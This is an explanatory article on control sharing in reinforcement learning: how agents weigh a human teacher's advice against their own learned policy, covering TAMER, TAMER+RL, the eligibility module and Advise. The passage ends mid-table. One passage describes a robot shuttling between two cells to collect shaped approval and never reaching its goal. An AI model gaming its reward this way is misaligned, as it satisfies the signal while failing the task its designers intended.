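# Control sharing between a human teacher and a learning agent: how confidence decides when advice is followed

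## Learning from reward and from a teacher: the basic ideas

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or robot that acts) improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a numerical reward to measure success. A person can speed this up by approving or disapproving of what the agent does, or by telling it what to do next. The agent's own experience and the teaching will sometimes favour different actions. In control sharing, a family of methods for such cases, either the agent's own policy or one derived from the teacher picks the action at each decision. A confidence criterion, a rule based on some measure of certainty, often determines which policy is used.

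Designers combine learning from reward with learning from a teacher because each has weaknesses. The survey *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) lists slow learning and dangerous exploration among the drawbacks of trial and error. Human teachers get tired, look away and make mistakes.

### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charging station in cell 5. The robot's state is the cell it stands in, and its actions are "left" and "right". Reaching the station brings a reward of 1 and ends the run, while every other step brings 0. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy is to always go right, but the robot doesn't know this at the start.

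In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the robot keeps a table of action values, or Q-values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward if the robot takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. After each step from state s to a new state s′, with reward r, the robot updates one entry:

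Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one that includes the step just taken. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, with every entry starting at zero. The robot wanders until it first steps from cell 4 into the station, which raises Q(4, right) to 0.5 and changes nothing else in the table. On the next run, the step from cell 3 to cell 4 brings no reward, but it leads to a cell whose best action now has value 0.5, so Q(3, right) becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Value spreads backwards from the station in this way, which is one reason learning from a distant reward is slow. After enough runs, the values for "right" in cells 4, 3, 2 and 1 settle at 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The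 value of "left" in cell 4 settles at 0.81, because a robot that steps back needs three steps to reach the station instead of one.

The robot needs a rule for choosing actions from the table. Under the ε-greedy rule, it usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one so that it keeps exploring. Under the softmax rule, it takes each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its Q-value. In cell 4, the final Q-values of 1 and 0.81 give "right" a probability of only 0.55. If the designer had set the reward at 100 instead of 1, the same formula would make "right" almost certain, even though the corridor and the robot's experience of it would be the same.

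Some agents store the policy separately from the values. In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how good each state is. The agent uses the gap between expected and observed value to adjust both.

### What a teacher can tell the agent

Najar and Chetouani define advice as teaching signals that a teacher can communicate without executing the task. In a demonstration, the teacher executes the task, for instance by driving the robot down the corridor with a joystick, and so controls what the robot does as well as what it learns. A robot that receives advice can still act otherwise. Control-sharing methods need this freedom because they decide when the robot follows the advice.

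Some advice is general, such as a rule that a teacher writes down before learning begins. Contextual advice depends on the state in which the teacher gives it, and the survey divides it into feedback on actions the agent has already taken and guidance about actions still to come. With evaluative feedback, the teacher indicates only whether an action was right or wrong, through a button, a spoken "bravo" or a number between −1 and 1. With corrective feedback, the teacher also indicates what the right action would have been. The narrowest form of guidance is the contextual instruction, which names one action to take next, such as "go right" when the robot is in cell 3.

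An instruction can carry more information than evaluative feedback. In the corridor, "wrong" is as informative as an instruction because only one other action remains. For a robot that can move in nine directions, "wrong" rules out one and leaves eight, so the robot has to keep trying until the teacher approves. An instruction identifies the action immediately. However, instructions need more preparation, because either a designer has to define which word or gesture stands for which action or the robot has to learn the mapping. In a fast task, the teacher may also have too little time to give an instruction.

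### Where advice enters the learning process

A Q-learning agent learns values from rewards, derives a policy from those values, and uses the policy to make each decision. Najar and Chetouani classify methods by whether the advice alters the rewards, the values, the policy, or the decision.

The most direct approach adds the teacher's approval to the reward, but this has a well-known problem. Suppose the teacher gives +1 only when the robot steps right from cell 2 to cell 3. Starting in cell 2, a robot that goes straight to the station collects 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 in discounted reward. A robot that shuttles between cells 2 and 3 forever collects 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² and so on, or about 5.26. A learning algorithm that correctly maximizes discounted reward therefore keeps the robot shuttling, and the robot never charges. The survey calls such loops positive circuits.

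Advice can instead change the values. The method then treats approval as a judgement on the action itself and adjusts Q(s, a) directly. Approval is an imperfect match for a Q-value, because a Q-value also reflects how far away the goal is (hence the 1, 0.9, 0.81 above) and a teacher's "good" does not include that distance.

Advice that acts on the policy changes the probabilities of actions. Some methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. Others train an advice model on past teaching to predict what the teacher would say in a given state. They then combine its output with the task policy, which the agent learns from its own experience of reward. Advice can also affect only the current decision. If the teacher says "right" in cell 3, the robot goes right, keeps no record of the instruction, and learns only from what happens next.

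Control sharing falls near the border between these last two. The survey classifies it under the policy because the agent keeps an advice model from one decision to the next. Knox and Stone (2012) gave the name to a rule that follows a model of the human's approval with a set probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, their paper, describes the method as affecting only action selection. Both descriptions are accurate, since the agent does keep the advice model, but the Q-table changes only through the experience that follows. With Q-learning, bad advice therefore adds nothing false to the table, though it wastes steps and can keep the robot away from states it needs to visit.

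### Switching and blending

Control sharing is a form of switching: one of two deciders picks the whole action. The main alternative is blending, which averages the two proposals. Rosenstein and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, compute the executed action as

a = k·aE + (1 − k)·aS

Here aE is the learning agent's action, including some random variation for exploration, and aS is the supervisor's action. The weight k, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of autonomy, and it varies with the state. In the robot-arm examples, k starts at 0, grows in regions that the arm visits often, and shrinks in regions that it rarely visits. So k in these examples measures familiarity, and an agent may visit a region often and still act badly there. An earlier report, *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture* (Rosenstein and Barto, 2002),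 gives a second interpretation of k in a footnote. When policies are random, k is the probability of taking the agent's action rather than the supervisor's, so one of the two actions is chosen instead of a blend of both.

The choice between the two matters most when the proposals conflict. Suppose a car is heading for a tree, and the agent proposes hard right (+1) while the teacher proposes hard left (−1). Either command would take the car past the tree. The blend equals 2k − 1, so with k = 0.5 it is 0, and the car goes straight ahead. If clearing the tree takes a command of at least 0.8 in either direction, the blend works only when k is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, which gives one side nearly all the control. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, describes the same dilemma for two safe routes through a field of obstacles, where near-equal weights produce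 an unsafe path, while very unequal ones either override the operator's safe choice or leave the operator without help.

A switch with k = 0.5 sends the car left or right, and either direction is safe if the switch draws once and keeps the result. If it draws again at every instant, the car may jerk right, then left, then right, and hit the tree. In the corridor, redrawing this often would make the robot move back and forth.

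Actions like those in the corridor often cannot be averaged. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "up" and "right", which do not combine into a third definite command. The paper instead blends the probabilities of actions. Mixing the task policy's probabilities with those of the teacher-derived policy, in proportions k and 1 − k, is equivalent to switching randomly between the two policies, with the task policy acting with probability k and the teacher-derived policy with probability 1 − k.

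Blending two proposals by averaging them does little harm when they are close together. Trautman shows that, in his model, the linear blend is the best solution if the person and the machine each have only one plausible course of action. A pure switch can be dangerous because it can give complete control to the party that has misjudged the situation. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, imagines a driver who looks up from reading, wrongly believes that the self-driving car is about to crash, and seizes the wheel.

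Robotics still uses both blending and full takeover. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) counts linear blending among the most widely used methods. It adds a safety stage after the blend because combining two collision-free commands can produce one that causes a collision. *SAPS* (2026), a system in which a person corrects a robot's trained policy by remote control, includes a full takeover mode and a mode that gives the person and the policy a fixed weight of one half each.

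### Confidence, reliability and calibration

Whether a system switches or blends, its designer must choose what determines the balance. Three quantities could serve this purpose, and they are easy to confuse.

The agent's confidence in its task policy is how strongly that policy prefers one action over the others in the current state. One measure is the margin, the probability of the most likely action minus that of the second most likely. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a system in which a person corrects a robot during training, uses this kind of confidence to give the person more control when the robot's policy is uncertain.

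The agent's confidence in its advice model is how strongly the model predicts one particular signal from the teacher. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses a closely related idea, in which the robot's share of control rises with its confidence that it has inferred what the user wants, up to a maximum of 0.8.

Teacher reliability is how often the teacher's signal, as the agent receives it, agrees with the best action. It depends on the person, the channel and the task, and the agent cannot determine it from its own tables. If the robot's speech recogniser returns "left" when the teacher says "right", reliability is low, however well the teacher knows the corridor. Trautman lists confidence in the robot's trajectory and the operator's reliability as separate factors that designers have used to set blending weights.

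An advice model can be highly confident even when the teacher is unreliable. Suppose the teacher stands facing the robot, mixes up left and right, and says "left" every time the robot is in cell 4. After 50 such instructions, a simple advice model that began with one imaginary count for each word gives "left" a probability of 51/52, or 0.98. The model correctly predicts what the teacher will say next, but the advice is wrong every time. Because systematic errors recur in the same situation, a model that counts signals becomes more confident with each repetition.

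Random errors have the opposite effect, making the model's confidence in its preferred action too low. If "right" is the correct action in cell 4 and a teacher says it 70 per cent of the time, erring independently otherwise, the model's probability for "right" settles near 0.7. Yet the majority of 50 such instructions will be correct more than 99 times in 100.

A machine can also be confident in a plan that is wrong. In another of his thought experiments, Trautman has a remote operator notice that a passage through some obstacles is closing and direct the robot to the right. The command arrives late, so the system has little confidence in it. The robot's view is blocked, so it is highly confident in the middle route. If the system weights the two by confidence and blends them, the robot heads for the closing passage.

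These cases lack calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often one is right. Of the decisions to which a well-calibrated agent assigns a confidence of 0.8, 80 per cent are right. An advice model's calibration depends on what it is used to predict. The model of the teacher who confuses left and right is well calibrated as a forecast of the teacher's next word but very badly calibrated as a forecast of the best action. Calibration also differs from skill, since a robot that picks between two actions by tossing a fair coin is perfectly calibrated if it reports a confidence of 0.5.

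A rule that gives control to the more confident decider needs both confidences to be calibrated against the same thing, the best action. Suppose the fully trained robot is in cell 4 with its mistaken teacher. The softmax policy gives the correct action a probability of 0.55 and the advice model gives the wrong one 0.98, so the rule turns the robot around one step short of the station. Setting the reward at 100 would reverse the outcome, although neither the robot nor the teacher would have learned anything new. Checking calibration also requires knowing which action was best. A researcher can work that out for a simulated corridor, but a robot still learning its task cannot.

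## Control sharing with approval and disapproval: TAMER+RL

Knox and Stone's method, which gave control sharing its name, uses a single number, β, to set how often a model of the trainer's approval picks the action. It does not compare the confidence of the two deciders. In their first experiments β followed a fixed schedule, while in later ones it depended on how recently the trainer had been teaching near the current state. Both versions build on TAMER, an earlier system in which the agent learned from the trainer alone.

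### How TAMER models approval

TAMER stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that the trainer has in mind a function H(s, a), which gives the approval that action a deserves in state s. The agent learns an estimate of this function, Ĥ(s, a), from the key presses, without using reward, and takes the action with the highest Ĥ in the current state.

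In the corridor, value takes several runs to spread back to cell 1, but a good trainer knows where the charging station is and approves of "right" in that cell from the start. A TAMER agent therefore doesn't add up future approval. It treats each signal as a label on a recent action and fits Ĥ by supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples.

In the 2009 experiments Ĥ was a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing the state and the action. If f is the list of features and w the list of weights, the prediction is w·f, and a signal h changes the weights as follows:

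w ← w + α (h − w·f) f

This resembles the Q-learning update without the term for future value. The agent makes no update when the trainer gives no feedback, because silence can mean satisfaction or inattention.

In mountain car, a standard problem used as one of the test tasks, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb one of them. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. Knox and Stone therefore assumed that a trainer presses a key 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the action being judged, with every delay in that range equally likely. Each past time step gets credit equal to the probability that the trainer meant it. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step is too recent to get credit. The step before it happened 0.15 to 0.3 seconds ago, which covers 0.1 of the range's 0.4 seconds, so it gets 0.25.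 The two before that get 0.375 each. The agent averages the features of these steps, weighted by credit, and makes one update.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained mountain-car agents. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers got their agents to clear about 66 lines per game by the third game. At that point, the earlier learning programs in the comparison cleared five or practically none. The best of those programs passed 580,000 lines after 3,000 games. Most TAMER trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. In mountain car, TAMER agents beat a well-tuned reward learner for about five episodes (attempts at the task) and then roughly matched it.

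TAMER agents also depend on disapproval to explore. Disapproval lowers the estimate for the current action until another action looks better. Suppose all estimates start at zero and an indulgent trainer mildly approves of the robot's first "left" in cell 3. Ĥ(3, left) rises above Ĥ(3, right), and the robot goes left there every time until the trainer objects. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), which uses TAMER as background, explores how a robot's appearance relates to overly positive feedback.

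### Approval as guidance, reward as the goal

TAMER agents learn quickly at first but reach limited final performance, which suggested combining TAMER with learning from reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, call the human signal rich but flawed and the reward signal poor but flawless. Reward is flawless only by definition, since it determines which behaviour counts as best. A trainer's approval contains more information per signal, but trainers are fallible and often have low standards. In the combined method, TAMER+RL, reward alone defines the goal, and Ĥ only helps the agent reach it. The influence of Ĥ has to fade, or the trainer's errors would remain in the agent's final behaviour.

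Human judgement has a different role in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known later technique, which developers use to train language models. The agent maximizes the reward that a model of human judgement predicts, so the human signal defines the goal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts TAMER among the first papers with a similar approach.

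Knox and Stone tried eight ways of adding Ĥ to a reward learner in 2010 and studied the four successful ones further in 2012. The designer chooses the initial β.

| Rule | How Ĥ enters | What it changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β·Ĥ(s, a) | Learning update |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β·Ĥ(s, a), wherever the agent uses Q | Learning update and choice of action |
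| Action biasing | The same sum, but only when the agent chooses an action | Choice of action |
| Control sharing | With probability min(β, 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ; otherwise let the base learner choose | Choice of action |

The last two rules can behave quite differently. Suppose the fully trained robot is in cell 4, with Q-values of 1 for "right" and 0.81 for "left", and a mistaken trainer has taught it an Ĥ of −0.5 for "right" and 0.5 for "left". With β = 0.1, action biasing compares 0.95 with 0.86 and the robot still goes right; it turns left only when β exceeds 0.19. Control sharing with β = 0.1 sends the robot left in one decision out of ten, however large the gap between the Q-values. At β = 0.3, action biasing sends the robot left every time, and control sharing does so only 30 per cent of the time. Only action biasing gives some weight to how strongly the agent prefers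 its own action. However, β in control sharing is a probability and means the same in every task, whereas in action biasing it has to suit the size of the rewards.

Control sharing has the same form as π-reuse, a rule that Fernández and Veloso proposed for a different purpose in their 2006 paper *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. Their agent follows a policy from an earlier task with probability ψ and otherwise acts ε-greedily on the policy it is currently learning. Replacing the old policy's action with the action that has the highest Ĥ, and ψ with min(β, 1), makes the two rules identical. In Fernández and Veloso's experiments, ψ started each episode at 1 and shrank by 5 per cent at every step, so the old policy mostly guided the early steps, whereas Knox and Stone reduced β between episodes.

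The base learners differed too: Fernández and Veloso require one that can learn about one policy while following another, as Q-learning can, whereas Knox and Stone used SARSA(λ), where λ refers to a way of passing each update back to earlier steps. SARSA's update uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the maximum over next actions, so while Ĥ picks many of the actions, the learned values describe the mixed behaviour, including the trainer's mistakes. If Ĥ keeps turning the robot around in cell 4, the value of stepping into cell 4 falls, which wouldn't happen with Q-learning. Bad advice can therefore distort the agent's values as well as waste steps, though the damage should fade as β shrinks and the agent gathers experience of its own.

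Fernández and Veloso also found that a poor guide can hinder learning. They simulated a robot in an office map of 24 by 21 cells, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, discounted by the time taken. When the robot reused a policy for a goal in the same room as the new goal, its average reward passed 0.15 within 100 episodes. When it reused either of two policies for very different goals, the average stayed below 0.05 over 2,000 episodes, which was worse than learning from scratch.

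### Mountain car and cart pole

In the 2010 experiments, which used only mountain car, the trainer finished before the reward learner started, so Ĥ no longer changed. Under control sharing, the probability that the agent followed Ĥ began at 1 and shrank by 2 per cent after each episode. The agent therefore followed Ĥ for every action in the first episode, about half of its actions after 34 episodes and 13 per cent after 100. Knox and Stone tested two versions of Ĥ, one from a trainer of middling success and one from the best of the nineteen trainers. Action biasing earned the most reward over 500 episodes, with control sharing second. They suggested that action biasing did better because its influence is gentler, whereas under control sharing each action either follows Ĥ completely or ignores it. Over the last 100 episodes, the two methods performed about equally.

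The reward learner's starting values strongly affected performance. Every step in mountain car costs a reward of −1, so values that start at zero are optimistic and can only fall. The agent tries the actions that score highest under Ĥ first, so their values fall first, and the untried actions then have higher values when the base learner chooses. With starting values of about −120, the values of the actions tried first could rise instead, and nearly all the combinations performed better. A designer who adds a teacher to an existing agent may therefore have to change settings that worked well without one.

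In 2012 Knox and Stone repeated the mountain-car experiments, with at least 40 runs of 500 episodes, and added cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The cart-pole runs lasted 150 episodes and used a single Ĥ that Knox or Stone had trained. A rule succeeded fully if it met four criteria, beating the reward learner alone and the TAMER policy alone in both total reward and performance at the end of the run.

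Action biasing and control sharing met all four criteria on both tasks. Q augmentation met them on cart pole but did significantly worse than the other two. In mountain car, reward shaping and Q augmentation outperformed SARSA(λ) on both measures and TAMER at the end of the run. On cart pole, reward shaping made no significant difference even at the best β that Knox and Stone tested.

Those comparisons show each rule at its best β, which a designer wouldn't know in advance. Knox and Stone therefore varied β and compared how each rule performed at its worst value, how wide a range of values helped, and whether any value worked on both tasks. The ranking was the same. Action biasing and control sharing did best, with no clear winner between them, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

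From this they concluded that a rule does better the more directly it changes the choice of action, and worse the more it changes the learning update. This is plausible, because reward shaping steers exploration only indirectly, by altering the signal the agent learns from, while action biasing and control sharing steer it directly and leave the reward unchanged. The evidence comes from two small tasks, one base learner and three trained models, so it doesn't establish a general law. Still, it gave researchers, who at the time mostly recommended reward shaping for human feedback, a good reason to reconsider.

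### Letting the trainer step in at any time

A schedule works well enough if teaching ends before learning from reward starts. It fails if the trainer can step in at any moment, because it gives Ĥ the same influence in a region the trainer has just taught as in one they have never visited. Knox and Stone's solution is the eligibility module, which recalculates β at each time step. It adapts eligibility traces, the records of recently visited states and actions that SARSA(λ) uses to pass updates back.

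1. The module describes the current state by a list of features f. These are overlapping bumps laid out in a grid over the possible states. Each feature is close to 1 when the state is near the centre of its bump and close to 0 when it is far away.
2. For each feature the module keeps a trace between 0 and 1, which records how recently the trainer has taught while that feature was active. The list of traces is e.
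3. On every time step with training switched on, each trace grows in proportion to its feature, up to a limit of 1: eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + a·fᵢ). Knox and Stone set a to 0.2.
4. On every time step without training, all the traces shrink by the same factor, slightly below 1.
5. The module then computes β = c·(e·f)/‖f‖₁. Here e·f multiplies each trace by its feature and adds up the results, and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the features.

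The fraction in the last step is an average of the traces, weighted toward the features most active in the current state. It measures how much the current state overlaps with recently taught ones. Its value is between 0 and 1, so β is between 0 and c. For control sharing, Knox and Stone set c to 2 in mountain car and 1 in cart pole.

They illustrate the calculation with a four-by-four grid of features. In a corner that the trainer has recently taught, the overlap might be 0.9, and in the opposite corner 0.05. With c = 2, the first state has β = 1.8, which control sharing caps at 1, so the agent always follows Ĥ there. The second state has β = 0.1, so the agent follows Ĥ in one decision out of ten.

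With c = 2, any overlap of at least one half gives Ĥ complete control, and the traces can reach that level quickly. Suppose a state activates just two features, at 1 and 0.5, and both traces start at zero. One training step raises the traces to 0.2 and 0.1 and the overlap to 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. After three steps in that state, the overlap is 0.5 and Ĥ has complete control there, which would take under half a second at mountain car's original pace of 150 milliseconds per step. Control fades more slowly. If the traces shrink by 1 per cent per step, a state with an overlap of 0.9 stays under the full control of Ĥ for another 58 steps after training stops, before the base learner begins to get a share.

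Knox and Stone tested the module with action biasing and control sharing on the same two tasks. Training began either at the first episode or after the agent had learned from reward alone for 20 episodes in mountain car or 25 in cart pole. One of the authors trained the agent. Sessions took about 8 minutes in mountain car and 15 in cart pole. Each run needed its own session, so there were only three runs per condition.

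Both rules earned more than SARSA(λ) in every condition. Relative to the spread of the results, the advantage was smallest for control sharing on cart pole with late training, where the agent still earned almost twice as much reward. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical significance. They are less careful about a second comparison, between agents that kept what they had already learned from reward when the trainer arrived and agents that started again. Keeping it was better in three of four cases and about equal in the fourth, and they say the results "conclusively show" a benefit. Because each condition had three runs and the expert trainer knew which method was running, the results are better read as a demonstration that the approach can work. The comparison with SARSA(λ) also doesn't isolate the module's contribution, because the SARSA(λ) agent had no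 teacher.

### What β leaves out

The module's β rises with recent teaching nearby. It is calculated from the features, the traces and c, and the traces grow whenever training is on, whichever key the trainer presses. So in cell 4, the teacher who mixes up left and right produces the same β as a good trainer who presses keys at the same moments. If β reaches 1, the confused teacher's robot turns around there every time.

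A trainer who alternately approves and disapproves of "right" also gains full control, although Ĥ then has hardly any preference between the two actions. So β doesn't measure confidence in the advice model, let alone the trainer's reliability. It also doesn't depend on the task policy, so a robot that has mastered the corridor yields to the trainer as readily as one that has just started learning.

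As Knox and Stone intended, this design lets the trainer see quickly that teaching has an effect, and the agent returns to learning from reward when the teaching stops. The gradual return also limits the harm from a bad trainer who stops teaching, but a trainer who keeps teaching the same mistake keeps control. Knox and Stone doubted that anyone could prove such a method correct "without brittle assumptions about the human". The later Advise algorithm explicitly makes such an assumption, and control sharing did badly in a comparison with it.

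They also warned that control sharing can make an agent hard to teach. The agent switches abruptly between two policies, so the trainer may see many different actions, good and bad, within a short time. In the earlier example, one key press spread its credit over three consecutive steps. If β is 0.5 and the agent chooses a policy independently at each step, the chance that the same policy chose all three actions is only one in four. Otherwise, the credit is spread over actions from both policies, and Ĥ may learn to credit one policy's action for the other's result. Even at β = 0.9, about 27 per cent of presses would credit actions from both policies. The problem disappears when β is 0 or at least 1, which is some argument for a module that moves β quickly between these extremes.

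### Raising β when the two policies agree

Sridharan (2011), in *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, proposed a different way of setting the weight on human feedback. His agent keeps its N best policies learned from reward, along with a separate policy learned from the person. For each reward-based policy i, it records a performance score pᵢ, such as the number of lines cleared in Tetris, and a degree of match mᵢ, such as how often that policy chooses the same action as the human-based one. The weight on the human feedback is then

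w = (p₁m₁ + … + p_N m_N) / (p₁ + … + p_N)

Suppose the three best policies clear 100, 80 and 20 lines and match the human-based policy in 90, 50 and 10 per cent of choices. The weight is (90 + 40 + 2)/200 = 0.66. The agent adds the weighted human signal to the signal from reward when it chooses an action. This makes the method closer to action biasing than to control sharing, but the same weight could serve as β in either.

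Unlike the eligibility module, this weight responds to the content of the teaching, so a trainer who contradicts every successful policy loses influence. However, agreement is an odd basis for deciding when to follow advice, because advice that matches what the agent would do anyway changes nothing. Early in learning, the agent's policies are poor and will often disagree with a good trainer, so the weight will be low when the trainer could help most. Counting better policies more heavily reduces this problem only once the agent has some good policies. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that advice is correct, since two policies can share the same mistake.

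Sridharan tested the method with four people who had little knowledge of the tasks. In Tetris, it cleared more lines than the same learner without human feedback, and more than a version in which the weight on the feedback shrank on a schedule, as in Knox and Stone's experiments. In keepaway, a simulated football exercise in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents, participants deliberately gave wrong feedback about one time in ten. The agents still kept the ball longer than agents without a teacher. Sridharan credits the changing weight, but the keepaway experiments didn't include a version with a scheduled weight, so they can't establish which part of the system made it tolerate the errors. Because the method uses a single weight for the whole task, it also can't separate situations the trainer understands from those where the trainer is always wrong.

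### Recent methods with the same switch

Recent work still uses the probabilistic switch, but the teacher is often a program and the advice names an action. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026), the agent stores each piece of advice for reuse. When it has no fresh advice, it searches its memory for similar past situations and follows the stored action with a probability that starts at 80 per cent and declines. This is policy reuse guided by memory. A neural network measures similarity from the last 16 states. On cart pole, the agent reused advice about 28,000 times on average, compared with 18 times when it required an exact match.

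The method sped up early learning on cart pole, on a version with continuous forces, and on a simulated four-legged robot. The agent also checks the advice by retrieving up to five similar memories and following the majority only if at least half of them agree. On cart pole this check can never reject advice, because one of the two actions always gets at least half the votes. Where actions are continuous, the agent averages the stored actions and rejects the average if those actions are too far apart. Neither version tests whether the advice was right. When Liang and Cruz reduced the simulated advisor's accuracy from 100 to 90 per cent on the four-legged robot, performance got worse, and they note that retrieval does not evaluate or correct the advice.

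*Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the idea behind the eligibility module. The teacher is a policy trained on a related task, and it picks the action only in states that resemble those it was trained on, with a probability that declines over time. The method measures this resemblance with an energy score, which is computed from the raw outputs of the teacher's neural network and tends to be higher in familiar states. Like the overlap in Knox and Stone's module, the score indicates where the teaching applies but not whether it is good.

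Their experiments with weaker teachers used a grid world of four rooms. A teacher at 96 per cent of optimal performance improved the student's results over learning from scratch by 46 per cent when it acted only in familiar states, and by 6 per cent when it acted everywhere. With a teacher at 15 per cent of optimal performance, the improvements were practically the same, at 12.8 and 12.5 per cent.

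## Feedback with a known error rate: the Advise algorithm

In control sharing, the designer has to choose β without knowing how good the trainer is. The Advise algorithm instead uses a number with a more definite meaning, the probability that the teacher's "right" or "wrong" is correct. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues call this probability the consistency of the feedback, C, in *Policy Shaping* (2013). They treat each signal as a label on the action just taken, an approach they call policy shaping, whereas Knox and Stone's methods treat it as an amount of approval. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly classes Advise as guidance that acts on the policy, and TAMER as a method that replaces the reward.

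### From labels to a probability

Suppose a teacher has labelled an action "right" u times and "wrong" v times in the same state, and that before any labels the action was as likely to be optimal as not. If the action is optimal, each label is "right" with probability C, so the labels have probability C^u (1 − C)^v. If it isn't optimal, C and 1 − C trade places and the labels have probability (1 − C)^u C^v. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is optimal is the first expression divided by the sum of the two. Dividing everything by C^v (1 − C)^v leaves

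C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), where Δ = u − v

With Δ = 3 and C = 0.8, the probability that the action is optimal is 0.512/(0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.98. With C = 0.55, the same three labels give about 0.65. Each "right" multiplies the odds that the action is optimal by C/(1 − C), which is 4 in the first case and 1.22 in the second. At C = 0.5 labels don't change the odds, and below 0.5 a "right" lowers them.

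Only the difference between the two counts matters. With C = 0.8, thirteen "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones give the same probability, 0.98, as three "right" labels alone. But a teacher that accurate would rarely give such mixed labels, which suggests that C is closer to 0.57, and the probability would then be 0.69. Advise can't use this evidence because the designer fixes C in advance.

The formula treats each action separately, so several actions in a state can be optimal. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the teacher has exactly one optimal action in mind. The probability of action a is then proportional to

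C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

This equals (C/(1 − C))^Δ(a), apart from a factor that all actions share. If Pac-Man can move in four directions and the teacher has labelled "up" as right once, with C = 0.8, the weights are 4 for "up" and 1 for each of the others. "Up" then has a probability of 0.57 and the others 0.14 each. In their published reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, the researchers argued that the assumption makes a single label more informative, because approval of one action is also disapproval of the rest. If a teacher approves of two actions, both still become more likely than the others, but more slowly.

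### Multiplying instead of switching

These probabilities form a feedback policy, Advise's advice model. The task policy comes from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a normal distribution of plausible values for each Q-value instead of a single number. The learner draws a value for every action many times, and an action's probability is the share of draws in which its value is highest. Advise multiplies the two policies action by action and rescales the results to add up to 1.

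If both policies give an action a probability of 0.8 and there is only one alternative, the product raises that action's probability to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Switching between the policies, or averaging them, would leave it at 0.8. With only two actions, however, the most probable action under the product is always the most probable one under the more confident policy. An agent that always takes the most probable action would therefore act exactly as if it had switched to the more confident policy.

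The difference becomes important with three or more actions. Suppose the policy learned from experience gives "up" a probability of 0.5, "left" 0.4 and "down" 0.1. The teacher, with C = 0.8, has twice labelled "up" as wrong and said nothing about the other two. The feedback policy then gives "left" and "down" equal probability, but multiplying the two policies gives "left" a probability of 0.75. A switch between the policies would choose either "up", which the teacher rejected, or one of the other two at random. Griffith and colleagues criticise control sharing in general because, even with a perfectly chosen β, the agent can't use both sources in the same decision.

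One reviewer objected that the product gives equal weight to both policies even if one is less reliable. The researchers replied that the probabilities already reflect reliability, since a value of C near one half makes the feedback policy almost flat and keeps the product close to the task policy. This is a good answer if both policies are well calibrated and their errors are independent. But Bayesian Q-learning tends to become certain too quickly, and the researchers corrected this by tuning an exploration parameter by hand, to 0.5 in one game and 0.0001 in the other. They describe C as the only input that Advise needs, which is true of the feedback policy but ignores the work of calibrating the task policy.

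### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in two small games. In Pac-Man, played on a 5×5 grid, the agent had to eat two pellets and avoid a ghost. The rewards were +500 points for winning, +10 for each pellet, −500 for losing and −1 for each time step. In Frogger, played on a 4×4 grid, the agent had to cross a road with two cars and two water hazards. A simulated teacher gave the labels using a hand-prepared list of optimal actions. In states with several optimal actions, the researchers took 10 points off all but one to fit the assumption of a single optimal action.

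The experiments varied the probability L that the teacher commented on an action and the probability C that the comment was correct. Each learning curve is the average of 500 runs of 300 episodes. In the scores below, 0 means the learner did no better than the same learner without a teacher, a negative score means it did worse, and 1 appears to be the largest possible gain.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Control sharing | Action biasing | Reward shaping |
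|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1.0, C = 1.0) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
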